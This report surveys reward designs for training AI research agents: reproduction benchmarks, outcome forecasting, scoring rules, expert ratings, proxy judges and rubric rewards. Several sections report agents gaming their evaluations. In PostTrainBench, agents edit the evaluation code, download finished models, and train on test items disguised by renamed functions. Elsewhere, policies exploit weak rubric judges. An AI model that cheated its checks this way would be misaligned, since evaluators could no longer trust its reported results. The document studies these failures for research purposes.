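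An evaluator can check a reproduction by running the agent's code and comparing the result with the number in the paper. The evaluator can also give partial credit for the share of a published gain that the agent recovers. One benchmark scores agents this way on speeding up the training of a small GPT-2 model. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the best agents on that benchmark recovered 46% of the human speedup when they had hints. Another benchmark, PaperBench, tests agents on replicating AI papers. Researchers use both benchmarks to test finished agents.

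The task gives the agent practice in close reading, since papers often omit settings that it must then guess, and in diagnosing problems when its first attempt falls short. The agent gets no reward for choosing the question or interpreting the results, because the paper supplies both.

This kind of reward also depends on the published number being right. Suppose a paper reports 78% accuracy because its authors tuned their method on the test set, and a careful rerun gives 74%. An agent that honestly submits the 74% run fails the check, while one that keeps changing the random starting values until a run lands near 78% passes. Alignment needs researchers who catch other people's mistakes, and this reward would train against that. Developers could use only results that several groups have confirmed, but that would leave far fewer tasks.

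### Improving a small model on a fixed budget

PostTrainBench gives an agent a base model, which can continue text but has not yet learned to follow instructions, along with a target benchmark, internet access and ten hours on one high-end graphics processor. The agent decides what data to collect and how to train the model, and an evaluator then runs the trained model on the benchmark. Four base models and seven benchmarks make 28 combinations. In the overall score, each benchmark's weight is 1 divided by the gap in performance between the base models and their makers' instruction-tuned versions. That gap is 83.5 points for function calling, which means writing correctly formed requests to software, and 27.5 points for competition mathematics. A point gained in mathematics therefore counts about three times as much as a point gained in function calling.

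In one example of the task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve a Gemma model at writing Python functions. It collected about 200,000 training examples and wrote a filter to remove any that resembled the test, but the training run hit a time limit after almost six hours, 38% of the way through. With under four hours left, the agent cut the data to 20,000 examples, finished a run, repaired a missing configuration file and trained once more. The model went from solving none of the problems to solving 37%.

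In the results Rank and colleagues published in March 2026, the best agent scored 23.2%, compared with 7.5% for the base models and 51.1% for the official instruction-tuned versions. Much of the gain over the base models may have come from teaching them to put answers in the right format, because they reached 18.1% without further training when the prompt included a few worked examples. *TrainExplorer* (2026) has since run the benchmark with newer agents, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so the March scores are a poor guide to current ability.

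Agents sometimes beat the official models on a single benchmark. GPT-5.1 Codex Max brought a Gemma model to 89% on function calling, where Google's own version scores 67%. This is easier than it sounds, because Google was building a general assistant and the agent's reward doesn't count any losses on other tasks.

PostTrainBench is a test, and its cost may deter developers from training on it. Each ten-hour attempt uses up to $30 of computing, not counting the cost of running the agent, so a thousand attempts would take 10,000 processor-hours and cost up to $30,000. Developers could avoid the run by rewarding the agent with a predicted score, though the reward could then be no more accurate than the prediction. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (Bansal, Pareja and colleagues, 2026) cites a system called WMRL that uses predicted scores this way.

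### Predicting a result before the run

Predicting a result draws on research taste, which Anthropic hoped cheap experiments could replace. The prediction is checked against a result that has already been measured.

Wen, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models*, collected pairs of competing methods from conference papers and labelled the one that won on more benchmarks as better. They trained GPT-4.1 on 6,000 pairs and tested it on 1,585 others, each with at least one method published after the model's training data ended. Accuracy rose from 51.9% to 77%. On a harder set of 45 pairs, the system got 29 right, while the majority vote of five specialists per pair got 22. The best specialist on each topic, chosen after the fact, would have got 27, so the system's lead over good human forecasters is small for a set of only 45 pairs.

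Mule and colleagues applied reinforcement learning to the same task. They trained Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, on about 10,600 of 11,488 pairs from public leaderboards. The model wrote out its reasoning and then named a winner. It received +3 for the right answer and −3 for the wrong one, with up to 1 point added or subtracted for format. In testing, a prediction counted as correct only if the model chose the right winner with the two ideas in both orders, so random guessing would score 25%.

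| | Held-out pairs from the same leaderboards | Other fields, 2024 onwards | Pairs from Wen, Si and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 25.3% | 12.6% | 20.1% |
| Trained directly on the labels | 77.1% | 45.7% | 63.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, after examples of reasoning | 71.4% | 49.1% | 67.5% |
| GPT-5, untrained | 61.1% | 46.0% | not reported |

Reinforcement learning did slightly better than direct training on the two less familiar test sets. In other fields, though, the trained model scored only three points higher than GPT-5, which had no special training.

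Newer models start out better at predicting experimental results. In October 2026, Bansal and colleagues had three models propose changes to solutions for eight Kaggle tasks, ran the changes, and asked five models to predict the new scores. Without training for this, Claude Opus 5.5 correctly predicted whether the score would rise or fall for 82% of 269 ideas. Its predictions explained about half of the variation in the size of the changes (R² = 0.49). Under simple assumptions, picking the idea it ranked highest would give about 70% of the gain from the best idea. Every model underestimated large effects, and accuracy varied widely by task. GPT-6 Astra's R² was 0.81 on one task and 0.02 on another.

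In *Language Models as AI Research World Models* (2026), predictors ranked untried changes more accurately when they could consult records of earlier experiments in the same environment. The paper suggests that this access could help more than switching to another model or allowing more reasoning. But the records are expensive to produce. About 2,600 experiments took more than 171,000 processor-hours, or roughly 66 hours each. At the prices that Rank and colleagues give, that would be around $165 to $200 per experiment.

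Training a model on prediction doesn't reward it for coming up with ideas, because it only judges ideas it is given. It also doesn't reward good explanations, since a right answer earns the same reward whatever reasoning came before it.

### Accuracy and honest probabilities

A researcher deciding which experiments to run needs to know how likely an idea is to win, and a reward for accuracy doesn't teach a model to estimate that. Suppose idea A beats idea B in 70% of similar cases. If the model gets a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and answers A with probability a, its average reward is 0.7a + 0.3(1 − a), which is 0.58 when a is 0.7 and 0.70 when a is 1. Training therefore pushes the model to answer A every time, just as it would if A won 99% of such cases. *Narrow Decision Models* (2026) notes that such training should leave a model overconfident for this reason.

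A proper scoring rule is a formula that pays best, on average, when the forecaster states its true belief. The Brier score is a common one. If the model gives A a probability p, the reward is −(p − y)², where y is 1 if A wins and 0 if it loses. When the true chance of A is q, the average reward is

−[q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²] = −q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

The model can't change the first term, and the second is zero only when p equals q. The two rewards compare as follows when q is 0.7.

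| Stated chance that A wins | Reward if A wins | Reward if B wins | Average Brier reward | Average accuracy reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | −0.20 | −0.30 | −0.23 | 0.70 |
| 0.70 | −0.09 | −0.49 | −0.21 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | −0.01 | −0.81 | −0.25 | 0.70 |
| 0.99 | −0.00 | −0.98 | −0.29 | 0.70 |

The accuracy reward gives all four forecasts the same score. The Brier rule gives the honest forecast of 0.70 the highest average score, while a confident 0.90 averages −0.25, the same as always forecasting 50%.

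The same idea works when a model only picks an answer. *Narrow Decision Models* describes a reward equal to 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability the model gave to the answer it picked. If A wins 70% of the time, a model that picks A with probability 0.9 gets a reward of 0.1 when A wins and −0.9 when it loses. The average is −0.2, so training lowers the probability. At 0.7 the average is zero and the probability stays where it is. *FutureWorld* (2026) trained an agent on questions about world events with the Brier reward, and the agent's forecasts improved.

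Calibration matters especially for alignment because Bowkis and colleagues describe the end product of an automated alignment programme as a calibrated probability that the next system is not scheming. But if an agent trained with a proper scoring rule also picked its own experiments, it would score highest by choosing those with near-certain outcomes, which are the least worth running. Under the negative Brier score, for example, an honest forecaster averages −0.21 on an event with a 70% chance of happening and −0.01 on one with a 99% chance.

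*Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) analyses a related trap, in which a model earns 1 for a correct answer plus a proper score, the logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome (right or wrong). An answer with a 50% chance of being right then averages 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while one with a 1% chance averages about −0.05. The model therefore does better by giving an answer it knows is wrong and reporting low confidence in it. Using the Brier score instead removes this trap.

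### How the checks fail

Some checks are wrong. Wen, Si and colleagues had students check their test pairs against the original papers, and the most common error was getting the direction of the metric wrong. A high rate of successful attacks is good in a paper that proposes an attack and bad in one that proposes a defence, and the automatic labelling sometimes confused the two. New annotators found 11% of a sample mislabelled in the first round of cross-checking and 2.5% in the fourth. Nobody checked the 6,000 training pairs in this way, so the model probably learned from a fair number of reversed labels. Cai and colleagues accepted a generated environment if it ran to the end and returned a finite score, which does not show that the score measures what the task description specifies.

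Published results also contaminate the tasks built from them, most simply when an agent or model has already read the answer. Wen, Si and colleagues guarded against this with their date cut-off and by limiting the papers that the system could look up. Mule and colleagues spread each period's ideas across both their training and main test sets, so Qwen3 may have read papers that compare the methods in the test. Its much lower scores on work from 2024 onwards fit that explanation, though that test also covered a different field. Ideas that worked are also more likely to be published. Wen, Si and colleagues' system was 77% accurate on published ideas but 63.6% accurate on a set of only 35 ideas from unpublished projects.

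In PostTrainBench, agents cheated even though the prompt forbade it. In early trials, one agent edited the evaluation code to inflate its score, and another downloaded a finished model instead of training one. Rank and colleagues tightened the rules and added an AI judge that inspected each run's code and data and gave cheaters the untrained model's score. In later tests, the judge still flagged 23 violations by five agents. Some were blatant, such as training on all 448 questions of a science benchmark ten times over. Claude Opus 4.6 went to more effort: it copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions, and it studied which test items its model had failed to write examples aimed at them.

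The function-calling benchmark made this mistake easy, because its public copy includes a subset labelled "train" that holds the test questions. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained on that subset for three of the four base models. The same agent beat Google on this benchmark, so the 89% is somewhat suspect, although the judge should have removed any run it caught.

Rank and colleagues see a link between ability and cheating, because Opus 4.6 had both the highest score and the most flags, 12 across 84 runs. The evidence for a general link is weak, since Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-highest score and no flags. *BAITBENCH* (2026) is a more controlled test that plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and measures how agents respond.

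Mule and colleagues trained a model on its scores, which no one did with the PostTrainBench agents. When they used reinforcement learning without first showing the model examples of reasoning, it stopped reasoning partway through training but kept earning the points for format. After they added a penalty for answers under 600 characters, the model repeated the same three or four sentences before naming a winner. Another version, which had started from good examples, gave shorter and shorter explanations, until it was justifying choices by calling one idea "more recent" when the descriptions contained no dates. The model that stopped reasoning still predicted 72.7% of the main test pairs correctly, slightly more than the versions that kept reasoning.

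## Ratings by expert researchers

The automatic checks in the last section reward an agent for a better score, a matching number or a correct forecast. An experienced researcher can also judge whether the question was worth asking, whether the experiment could answer it, and whether the results support the conclusion. Suppose an agent proposes to test whether a model hides its abilities by asking it repeatedly and counting how often it says yes. A program could confirm that the code runs and the count is right, but a researcher would object that a model trained to hide its abilities would probably deny doing so, and would give the plan a low rating before anyone spent money on it.

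*Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (Goel, Hazra et al., 2025) compares feedback on research plans to scientific apprenticeship, in which an adviser criticises a student's plan before the student runs it. In that study, experts compared plans by judging which did more to rule out competing explanations and which would probably lead to better results. *Ideation Arena* (Chen, Zhao et al., 2026) argues that research ideas need expert judges because a fluent proposal can fail to address a meaningful problem or rest on weak assumptions. An expert can also reward honesty that an automatic check would penalise, such as an agent's report that it could not reproduce a published number.

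### What the ratings would cost

Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained a model directly on an expert's scores, which took on the order of 100,000 scored outputs. The expert was another AI model, so the scores were cheap.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024) is the best guide to what people would charge. Si, Yang and Hashimoto paid 79 natural language processing researchers to review proposals that averaged about 900 to 1,200 words. Reviews took 31.7 minutes on average and included about 230 words of reasons. In the study by Goel and colleagues, each expert had 45 minutes to compare two plans. The table also includes the two-hour assessment from the first section. The table assumes a working year of 2,000 hours and the $150 an hour that Anthropic paid human researchers in its August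 study.

| Time per rating | 100,000 ratings | 10,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| 31.7 minutes | 52,800 hours, 26 working years, $7.9 million | 5,280 hours, 2.6 working years, $0.8 million |
| 45 minutes | 75,000 hours, 38 working years, $11 million | 7,500 hours, 3.8 working years, $1.1 million |
| 2 hours | 200,000 hours, 100 working years, $30 million | 20,000 hours, 10 working years, $3 million |

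A large AI company could pay any of these sums, but finding the people would be harder. At the shortest time in the table, 100,000 ratings would take about 88 hours each for the roughly 600 people who worked full-time on catastrophic risks from AI in 2025. Developers also usually need many training runs to get one right. Si and colleagues paid only $25 per review, but most of their reviewers were PhD students and postdocs, and a developer might want more senior judges for alignment work.

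The ratings would also arrive slowly. Ye and Benton trained on 128 plans per step, and the model can't take the next step until someone has scored them all. At 31.7 minutes each, that is 68 hours of expert time per step. Working in parallel, 25 experts would need about a year to produce 100,000 ratings. Goel and colleagues avoided this delay by using an AI judge throughout training. Only after training did their 25 experts spend 225 hours comparing the trained and untrained models.

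### Letting a cheaper judge do most of the scoring

Ye, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, and Benton, of Anthropic, looked for a way to use far fewer expert ratings when experts can judge the work well but can't judge enough of it. Their method trains the policy on scores from a cheap AI judge and uses the expert ratings to keep that judge accurate.

The policy was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Given a proposal for an alignment research project, it had to write a plan of about 1,000 words for the best first experiment. One researcher had to be able to finish the experiment in about a week, on a computing budget of $30,000 a month, without making further design decisions. The plan also had to justify running this experiment first, based on how much it would reveal for the time it took. The proposals, about 300 for training and 60 for testing, came from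 past participants in the ML Alignment and Theory Scholars programme and the Anthropic Fellows Program.

Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, stood in for the human expert. It wrote a detailed report on each plan's strengths and weaknesses, then scored the plan from 0 to 100. A score of 50 meant a plan that a median alignment researcher might write, and 100 meant one from a world-class researcher. It was told to consider taste in the choice of experiment as well as the soundness of the details. The proxy judge, which was less expensive to run, was based on Haiku 4.5 itself, so it was about as capable as the model it scored.

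Ye and Benton set two reference points. Training directly on Opus's scores raised the average by 18 points before the plans began to become alike. They stopped the run there manually and defined the gain as 100% of the performance gap. Training Haiku on scores from an unmodified Haiku judge with the same grading instructions recovered 39% of the gap, or about 7 points. For that figure, Opus checked the policy every 50 to 100 steps, and they kept the last version before its scores fell. Without those checks, training would have continued past the peak.

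The first version of their method leaves the judge's weights alone and changes its instructions.

1. The policy writes fresh plans, and Opus grades a sample of them.
2. Opus reads ten of these plans with its own gradings and the proxy's, then writes a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, that should bring the proxy's scores closer to its own. It produces ten such rubrics.
3. The proxy tries each rubric on a set of 960 plans that Opus has graded. The three rubrics that match Opus best together form the new proxy.
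4. The policy trains on the proxy's scores for 50 steps.
5. Opus scores 100 new plans. If the average has fallen by less than one standard deviation, training continues for another 50 steps. If it has fallen by more, the policy is over-optimising, and the process starts again from step 1.

Ye and Benton check so often because they found over-optimisation hard to reverse once it had happened.

### How closely a proxy has to match the expert

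A proxy can match the expert well even if it is much more lenient, because reinforcement learning uses only how a score compares with its group's average. For example, if Opus and the proxy each score four plans for the same proposal, training would use only how each plan's score compares with that scorer's average for the four.

| Plan | Opus | Proxy | Opus, relative to its average | Proxy, relative to its average |
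|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 70 | −15 | −10 |
| B | 50 | 80 | −5 | 0 |
| C | 60 | 75 | +5 | −5 |
| D | 70 | 95 | +15 | +15 |

The proxy's scores are 25 points higher than Opus's on average, and it ranks B above C, while Opus ranks C above B. The correlation between the last two columns is still 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. Ye and Benton compute this correlation for each proposal and average the results.

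They also derive why it matters. If one training step makes each plan more or less likely in proportion to the proxy's relative score, then

change in average expert score ≈ step size × average of (expert score × proxy's relative score)

The right-hand side is positive whenever the two judges are positively correlated, so even a mediocre proxy should improve the policy. In the experiments, however, the formula often predicted a gain while the expert's score was falling. Ye and Benton suggest that losses can be much more sudden than gains, because outputs may become incoherent, overlong or full of invented claims. The correlation also shrank during training, so a good match at the start didn't guarantee one a few hundred steps later.

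### Rewriting the judge's instructions or retraining it

The second version of the method retrains the proxy to imitate Opus's complete written gradings. For the alignment plans, the proxy was first trained on 3,000 or 6,000 gradings, then on another 1,500 or 3,000 every 250 steps, for plans that the policy had just written. These proxies were robust enough that Ye and Benton updated them on a fixed schedule instead of waiting for the expert's score to fall.

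They ran the same methods on a second task, in which Qwen3-8B wrote short stories and Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert. The table gives the share of the performance gap recovered, and how many times fewer expert samples the method needed than direct training.

| Method | Alignment plans | Short stories |
|---|---|---|
| Unmodified proxy as judge | 39% | 8% |
| Using expert feedback to rewrite the policy's own prompt | 25% | 0% |
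| Rewriting the proxy's instructions | about 35%, 30 times fewer | up to 35%, 50 times fewer |
| Retraining the proxy on written gradings | 100%, 10 times fewer | about 80%, up to 20 times fewer; 100%, 3 times fewer |

On the alignment plans, rewriting the proxy's instructions did no better than leaving them unchanged. Further rounds of rewriting didn't help, and neither did showing the proxy examples of Opus's gradings. Ye and Benton suspect that a more capable model gains less from explicit guidance on how to grade. The method also used most of its expert samples to choose between rubrics and watch for over-optimisation, because a clean measurement of the correlation takes about a thousand samples.

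Retraining the proxy did work, and the results on stories are some evidence that fresh feedback was the reason. Ye and Benton restarted policy training from scratch with proxies from different rounds. The proxy trained only on the untrained model's stories did not recover the full gap, but the proxies from the second and third rounds did. A judge apparently needs to be trained on the kinds of output that the policy learns to produce, including those that exploit the judge's weaknesses.

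By the estimate above, cutting 100,000 ratings to 10,000 would reduce the time needed from about 26 working years to under three. A single team could do that, provided that human ratings work as well as Opus's did.

### Written feedback and bare scores

Ye and Benton also tested, on the stories only, whether the proxy needs the expert's written reasons. They trained one proxy to predict only Opus's numerical score, using as much data as the largest written-feedback run, which began with 20,000 graded stories. The policy over-optimised against this proxy within 200 steps in every round. Each update made the proxy agree with Opus again on the latest stories, but the agreement decayed within a few hundred steps. The proxy trained on full written gradings lasted much longer.

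A plausible explanation is that a score carries little information about its cause, while a written critique identifies the fault. A story could get 62 because its plot fell apart or because its prose was full of clichés, and the score would be the same. A proxy trained only on scores can match many of them by picking up on surface features that happen to go with good stories, and the policy can then produce those features without writing better stories.

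However, the proxy trained on written gradings also wrote out its reasoning before scoring a new story, while the other proxy gave only a number. Some of the extra robustness may come from that reasoning rather than from the training data, and the experiment can't separate the two effects.

Ye and Benton showed the proxy Opus's written feedback without the scores, had it write its own gradings, and trained it on the ones that didn't mention the feedback. It recovered about 80% of the gap, the same as a proxy that had also seen Opus's scores and trained on a similar amount of data. If this carries over to people, researchers could write ordinary comments on a plan and leave the scoring to the proxy.

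### What the experiment leaves open

The study's main limitation is that no human expert rated anything in it. Nobody ran the planned experiments either. The 100% means that Opus 4.5 scored Haiku's plans as highly as it did when Haiku was trained directly on Opus's scores. If Opus overvalues some kind of plan, every method that successfully copied its judgement would have copied that error too.

Haiku may also imitate Opus more easily than it would a person. Both are Anthropic models, and the unmodified Haiku judge already agreed with Opus well enough to recover 39% of the gap. Ye and Benton acknowledge that using a language model simplifies real expert preferences, though they add that Opus's gradings varied a good deal.

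Ye and Benton ran each method with only one or two random seeds, on two tasks. Runs with identical data but different seeds differed noticeably, although they say the differences between methods were larger. I trust the exact factor of ten less than the broad finding that retraining the proxy beats rewriting its instructions.

### How far experts agree

Members of a human panel would also disagree with each other. To measure this disagreement, Si and colleagues split the reviewers of each idea into two halves, used one half's scores to pick out the top and bottom quarters of the ideas, and checked how often the other half's scores put those ideas on the same side. The halves agreed 56.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Reviewers of finished papers at two AI conferences reached 66.0% and 71.9% on the same measure. Si and colleagues think agreement is lower for ideas because reviewers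 have no experimental results to judge, which is also true of reviewers of research plans.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues collected over 6,000 votes from 105 computer scientists, who compared pairs of AI-generated ideas and could choose either idea, a tie, or "both bad". Raters of the same pair agreed on overall quality 56.8% of the time, which is further above chance than it looks because they had four options. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.61. In *What Proves You Wrong* (2026), alpha was 0.24 when annotators chose the better of two research proposals. In *IdeaScientist* (2026), two experts scored 50 proposals, and their scores correlated at 0.56.

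Raters probably agree more when the ideas differ more in quality. Chen, Zhao and colleagues compared 14 language models and several research agents of very uneven ability, whereas *What Proves You Wrong* compared only four models. If raters do agree less on ideas of similar quality, they would find it hard to provide ratings for reinforcement learning, because they would have to rank several plans that the same model wrote for the same proposal.

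Experts do better at comparing whole systems. When Chen, Zhao and colleagues recomputed their ranking of models with a random half of the annotators, it hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.98. In a study by Goel and colleagues, three experts judged plans for each of 100 research goals. They preferred the trained model's plan in 70% of their verdicts, and by 31 to 2 on the goals where all three agreed. The experts evidently shared a general preference for the trained model, but the unanimous verdicts are no evidence that they agreed on which particular plans were better, which is what training depends on. If every verdict had been an independent draw with a 70% chance of favouring the trained model, about 34 goals would have had unanimous verdicts for it and 3 against.

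### What a single overall score leaves out

The overall scores in these studies depended little on feasibility. In Si and colleagues' study, reviewers' overall scores correlated at 0.85 with excitement and 0.73 with novelty, but at only 0.10 with feasibility. Goel and colleagues' experts preferred the trained model's plans overall, even though they judged those plans more feasible in only 36% of comparisons. A model trained on such scores would learn to write exciting plans and would receive little penalty for making them impractical.

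Asking for a separate feasibility score may not solve this. In *Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context* (2024), six experts rated 22 ideas about partial differential equations. Even the average of their feasibility ratings had poor reliability, at 0.45 where 1 is perfect.

Experts sometimes disagree because they have different views of what good work is. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback* (2026), three experts rated AI replies about mental health and disagreed systematically because they held different positions on what an AI system should do. Averaging their ratings raised reliability to 0.56 at best, and to only 0.22 on whether the replies kept to proper boundaries. Alignment researchers also disagree about which problems matter, so averaging their scores could hide a dispute that the developer should settle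 before training.

### From agreement to accuracy

Under simple assumptions, agreement between raters gives an estimate of how often each one is right. Suppose that one of two plans really is better, and that each expert independently picks it with probability p. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Solving for p gives the second column below. The other columns give the accuracy of a majority vote.

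| Agreement between two experts | One expert is right | Majority of three | Majority of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| 56% | 67% | 75% | 80% |
| 66% | 78% | 88% | 93% |
| 72% | 83% | 92% | 96% |

The 56% is roughly what Si and colleagues found for ideas, though they compared halves of a panel, so the conversion is approximate. On these figures, a single expert would misjudge about a third of pairs of plans. Similarly, if two experts' scores correlate at 0.56, one expert's scores should correlate at about 0.75 with the average of a very large panel, and the average of three experts' scores at about 0.89.

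Three ratings for each of 10,000 plans would take about 15,800 hours at the pace of Si and colleagues' reviewers, three times as long as one rating each. Collecting one rating each on three times as many plans may be better, because a proxy that learns from all of them can average out unrelated mistakes in the ratings. A single model gave all of Ye and Benton's expert ratings, so they didn't face this choice, and their tenfold saving may shrink with a human panel.

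Disagreement among experts also makes a proxy harder to check. In *MA-Bench* (2026), a test of operational planning, four experts split two against two on 26 of 190 items, so those items had no majority verdict to compare with an AI judge's. Developers checking whether a proxy has drifted from the experts would have the same problem, and would need more expert ratings for each check.

The formula assumes that experts make mistakes independently. If they share mistakes, they agree more often than their accuracy justifies, and their true accuracy is lower than the table suggests. The studies of agreement covered ideas in computer science and mathematics but included few alignment proposals. Si and colleagues offered seven topics, including safety, and 5 of their 49 human-written ideas were about safety. Agreement on alignment proposals could well be lower, since researchers dispute the aims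 as well as the methods.

Expert ratings can only be checked against research results. In the forecasting test by Wen, Si and colleagues, specialists did no better than guessing on the harder pairs, though predicting a benchmark winner is only part of judging research. Si and colleagues proposed a more direct test, in which researchers carry out the rated ideas as full projects and the ratings are compared with the results.

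## AI judges that score research against written criteria

Expert ratings come too slowly to guide every step of training, so developers often use an AI judge, a language model that scores another model's output. In *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning*, Ye, Yue and colleagues (2025) trained a model on medical questions at Ant Group, a Chinese technology company. At each training step, the judge checked 128 answers against about 11 criteria each, giving roughly 1,400 verdicts. This took between four and five minutes on 32 graphics processors, while experts would need 68 hours to rate 128 research plans.

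A rubric also makes the judge's task more definite by replacing a single overall verdict with yes-or-no questions, such as whether the plan includes a control group. People usually agree on the answers. In *Idea2Plan* (2025), two annotators who checked AI-written research plans gave the same answer to 88.4% of the rubric questions. The best AI judge, GPT-5, came close to the annotators' final answers, with an F1 score of 0.937, where 1 would mean it credited nothing wrongly and missed nothing. However, checking whether a plan contains something is easier than judging whether the plan is good.

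### How a rubric becomes a reward

Each criterion in a rubric has a weight, which is positive for a feature the plan should have and negative for one it should avoid. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual calculation:

reward = (weights of good features present + weights of bad features absent) / (total of all weights, ignoring minus signs)

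Suppose an agent plans an experiment to find out whether a model hides its abilities, and the rubric has four criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Does the plan do this? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Also tests a model that is known to hide an ability | 5 | Yes | 5 |
| States which result would count against the hypothesis | 3 | No | 0 |
| Fits the computing budget | 2 | Yes | 2 |
| Relies on the model's own account of its abilities | −4 | Yes | 0 |

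The reward is 7/14 (0.5). It would rise to 11/14 (0.79) if the agent stopped relying on the model's own account, and to 10/14 (0.71) if the agent only added a sentence about which result would count against the hypothesis. The sentence is much easier to write than a new experimental design, so training will probably produce it sooner.

Ye and colleagues use a slightly different rule, subtracting the penalties and dividing by the positive weights alone, so the same plan gets (5 + 2 − 4)/10, or 0.3. The choice hardly affects training, because both studies use GRPO, which standardises the scores within each group and so removes the difference between the two rules. A difference remains only when the penalties exceed the points earned, because Ye and colleagues then set the reward to zero.

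A rubric reward can fail because the judge answers a question incorrectly or because the rubric leaves out something important. Mahmoud and colleagues designed their experiment to separate these two problems. Before that, a team at Meta had used rubrics to train a model on research plans.

### Training on plans drawn from published papers

Writing rubrics by hand for thousands of research problems would take almost as much expert time as rating the plans, so Goel and colleagues had language models extract the rubrics from papers.

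1. Llama-4-Maverick reads a paper and describes up to three of its insights. For each one, it writes a research goal, 15 criteria and a reference solution.
2. Claude Sonnet 4 cuts the 15 criteria to ten, scores the results and keeps the best set from each paper.
3. The policy receives only the research goal and writes a plan of at most 750 words.
4. The judge receives the plan, the criteria and the reference solution. For each criterion, it lists any of seven general guidelines that the relevant part of the plan violates, such as vagueness, an overlooked flaw or needless cost. The criterion counts as satisfied only if that list is empty.
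5. The reward is the share of the ten criteria that the plan satisfies, minus 1 if the plan is too long or in the wrong format. A plan that satisfies seven criteria earns 0.7 at 700 words and −0.3 at 800.

The main training set contained 6,872 goals from papers accepted at two machine-learning conferences. One goal was to improve the documentation that language models read when they use software tools. About half of its criteria repeated requirements in the goal, for example that the method be fully automatic. The rest covered things the goal didn't mention, such as a rule for when to stop revising. Of the criteria that experts saw in the human study, they rated 84% as at least necessary for a good plan.

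The judge was a frozen copy of the policy, Qwen3-30B, from before training. It can judge plans that it couldn't have written because, unlike the policy, it sees the criteria and the reference solution. Goel and colleagues also wanted a method that would work for a company that trains the world's most capable model and so has no stronger model to use as a judge.

Training a smaller policy, Qwen3-4B, raised the share of criteria it satisfied from 12.0% to 29.7%. The share reached only 20.9% when the grading omitted the criteria drawn from each paper, and 19.8% when it omitted the general guidelines. Training the same model to imitate the reference solutions lowered the share to 3.4%, because the model copied their style and began to ignore explicit requirements.

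For the final test, three stronger models graded the plans of the 30-billion-weight policy. On the average of their published scores, training raised the share of satisfied criteria from 25.6% to 31.4% on machine-learning goals. Separately trained versions improved from 27.3% to 30.6% on preprints from eight subjects and from 39.6% to 45.0% on medical papers. These relative gains of 12% to 23% are close to the 12% to 22% in the abstract, although a passage in the results gives 10% to 15%. GPT-5, without this training, satisfied 46.5% of the machine-learning criteria.

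### When to stop, and what the experts preferred

The frozen judge's scores rose throughout training, but Claude Sonnet 4, which Goel and colleagues used as a stronger check, stopped agreeing with them after about step 120. Later plans contained more superfluous detail, which may have misled the weaker judge. The frozen judge also rated the plans as increasingly economical, while Claude rated them as less so. The general guidelines already included a rule against needless cost, but the frozen judge, which gave the rewards, couldn't apply it well.

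Goel and colleagues therefore used the policy from step 100. Unlike the training itself, deciding when to stop required outside supervision, and they acknowledge that a developer of a frontier model would need human experts for that decision.

In the human study, the experts preferred this step-100 policy's plans overall. They favoured them in 77% of comparisons on meeting the goal's requirements and 73% on soundness, but only 44% on clarity about how to carry them out. The average score rose from 7.31 to 7.89 out of 10. The experts judged only the written plans, which nobody carried out.

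After catching an annotator using a language model in a pilot, the researchers hid instructions in white text in the guidelines to help ensure that the judgements came from humans. Anyone who pasted the task into a chatbot would get an answer with a telltale phrase.

### A judge that changes with the policy

Ye and colleagues had the current policy grade its own answers during training, so the grader changed along with the model. They trained Qwen3-32B on 4,000 of the easier conversations in HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. GPT-4.1 then graded the model's answers to 1,000 hard ones.

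| | Score on the hard conversations |
|---|---|
| Untrained | 0.147 |
| Trained with a frozen copy as judge | 0.446 |
| Trained with the current policy as judge | 0.486 and 0.500 in two runs |
| GPT-5, as OpenAI reported | 0.462 |

Ye and colleagues had a model grade its own work during training and checked its grades against physicians' verdicts. The grading did not get worse as training went on, though one might expect a model that marks its own work to become more lenient. Self-grading also saved computing power, because a frozen judge had needed as many processors as the training itself.

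The answers grew longer until they reached the limit, and they became less concise and readable. In Goel and colleagues' study, the 750-word cap prevented the increase in length. HealthBench also had two advantages that research lacks: physicians wrote its criteria, and the test conversations came from the same benchmark as the training ones. When Ye and colleagues trained on machine-written conversations and criteria instead, the gains were smaller. GPT-4.1 scored the final answers against rubrics of the same kind, so a quality the rubrics omitted could have declined considerably without affecting the result.

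### Credit that stronger judges refuse

Mahmoud and colleagues, at the data company Scale AI, studied how much of a rise in rubric score reflects real improvement. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical and science questions, once with GPT-4o-mini as the judge and once with the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 scored the same answers against the same criteria, but its scores were not used in training.

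Every 25 steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous check. The exploitation rate is the share of these criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. This measure is cautious because it leaves out credit that the untrained model already received and does not count a criterion as exploited if even one panel member credits it.

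With the weak judge, the share of new credit that no panel member would give rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on science. The panel's own scores levelled off early while the weak judge's scores kept climbing. With the strong judge, the share stayed between 15% and 28% and did not increase. Policies with 14 and 32 billion weights exploited the weak judge in much the same way as the smaller policy.

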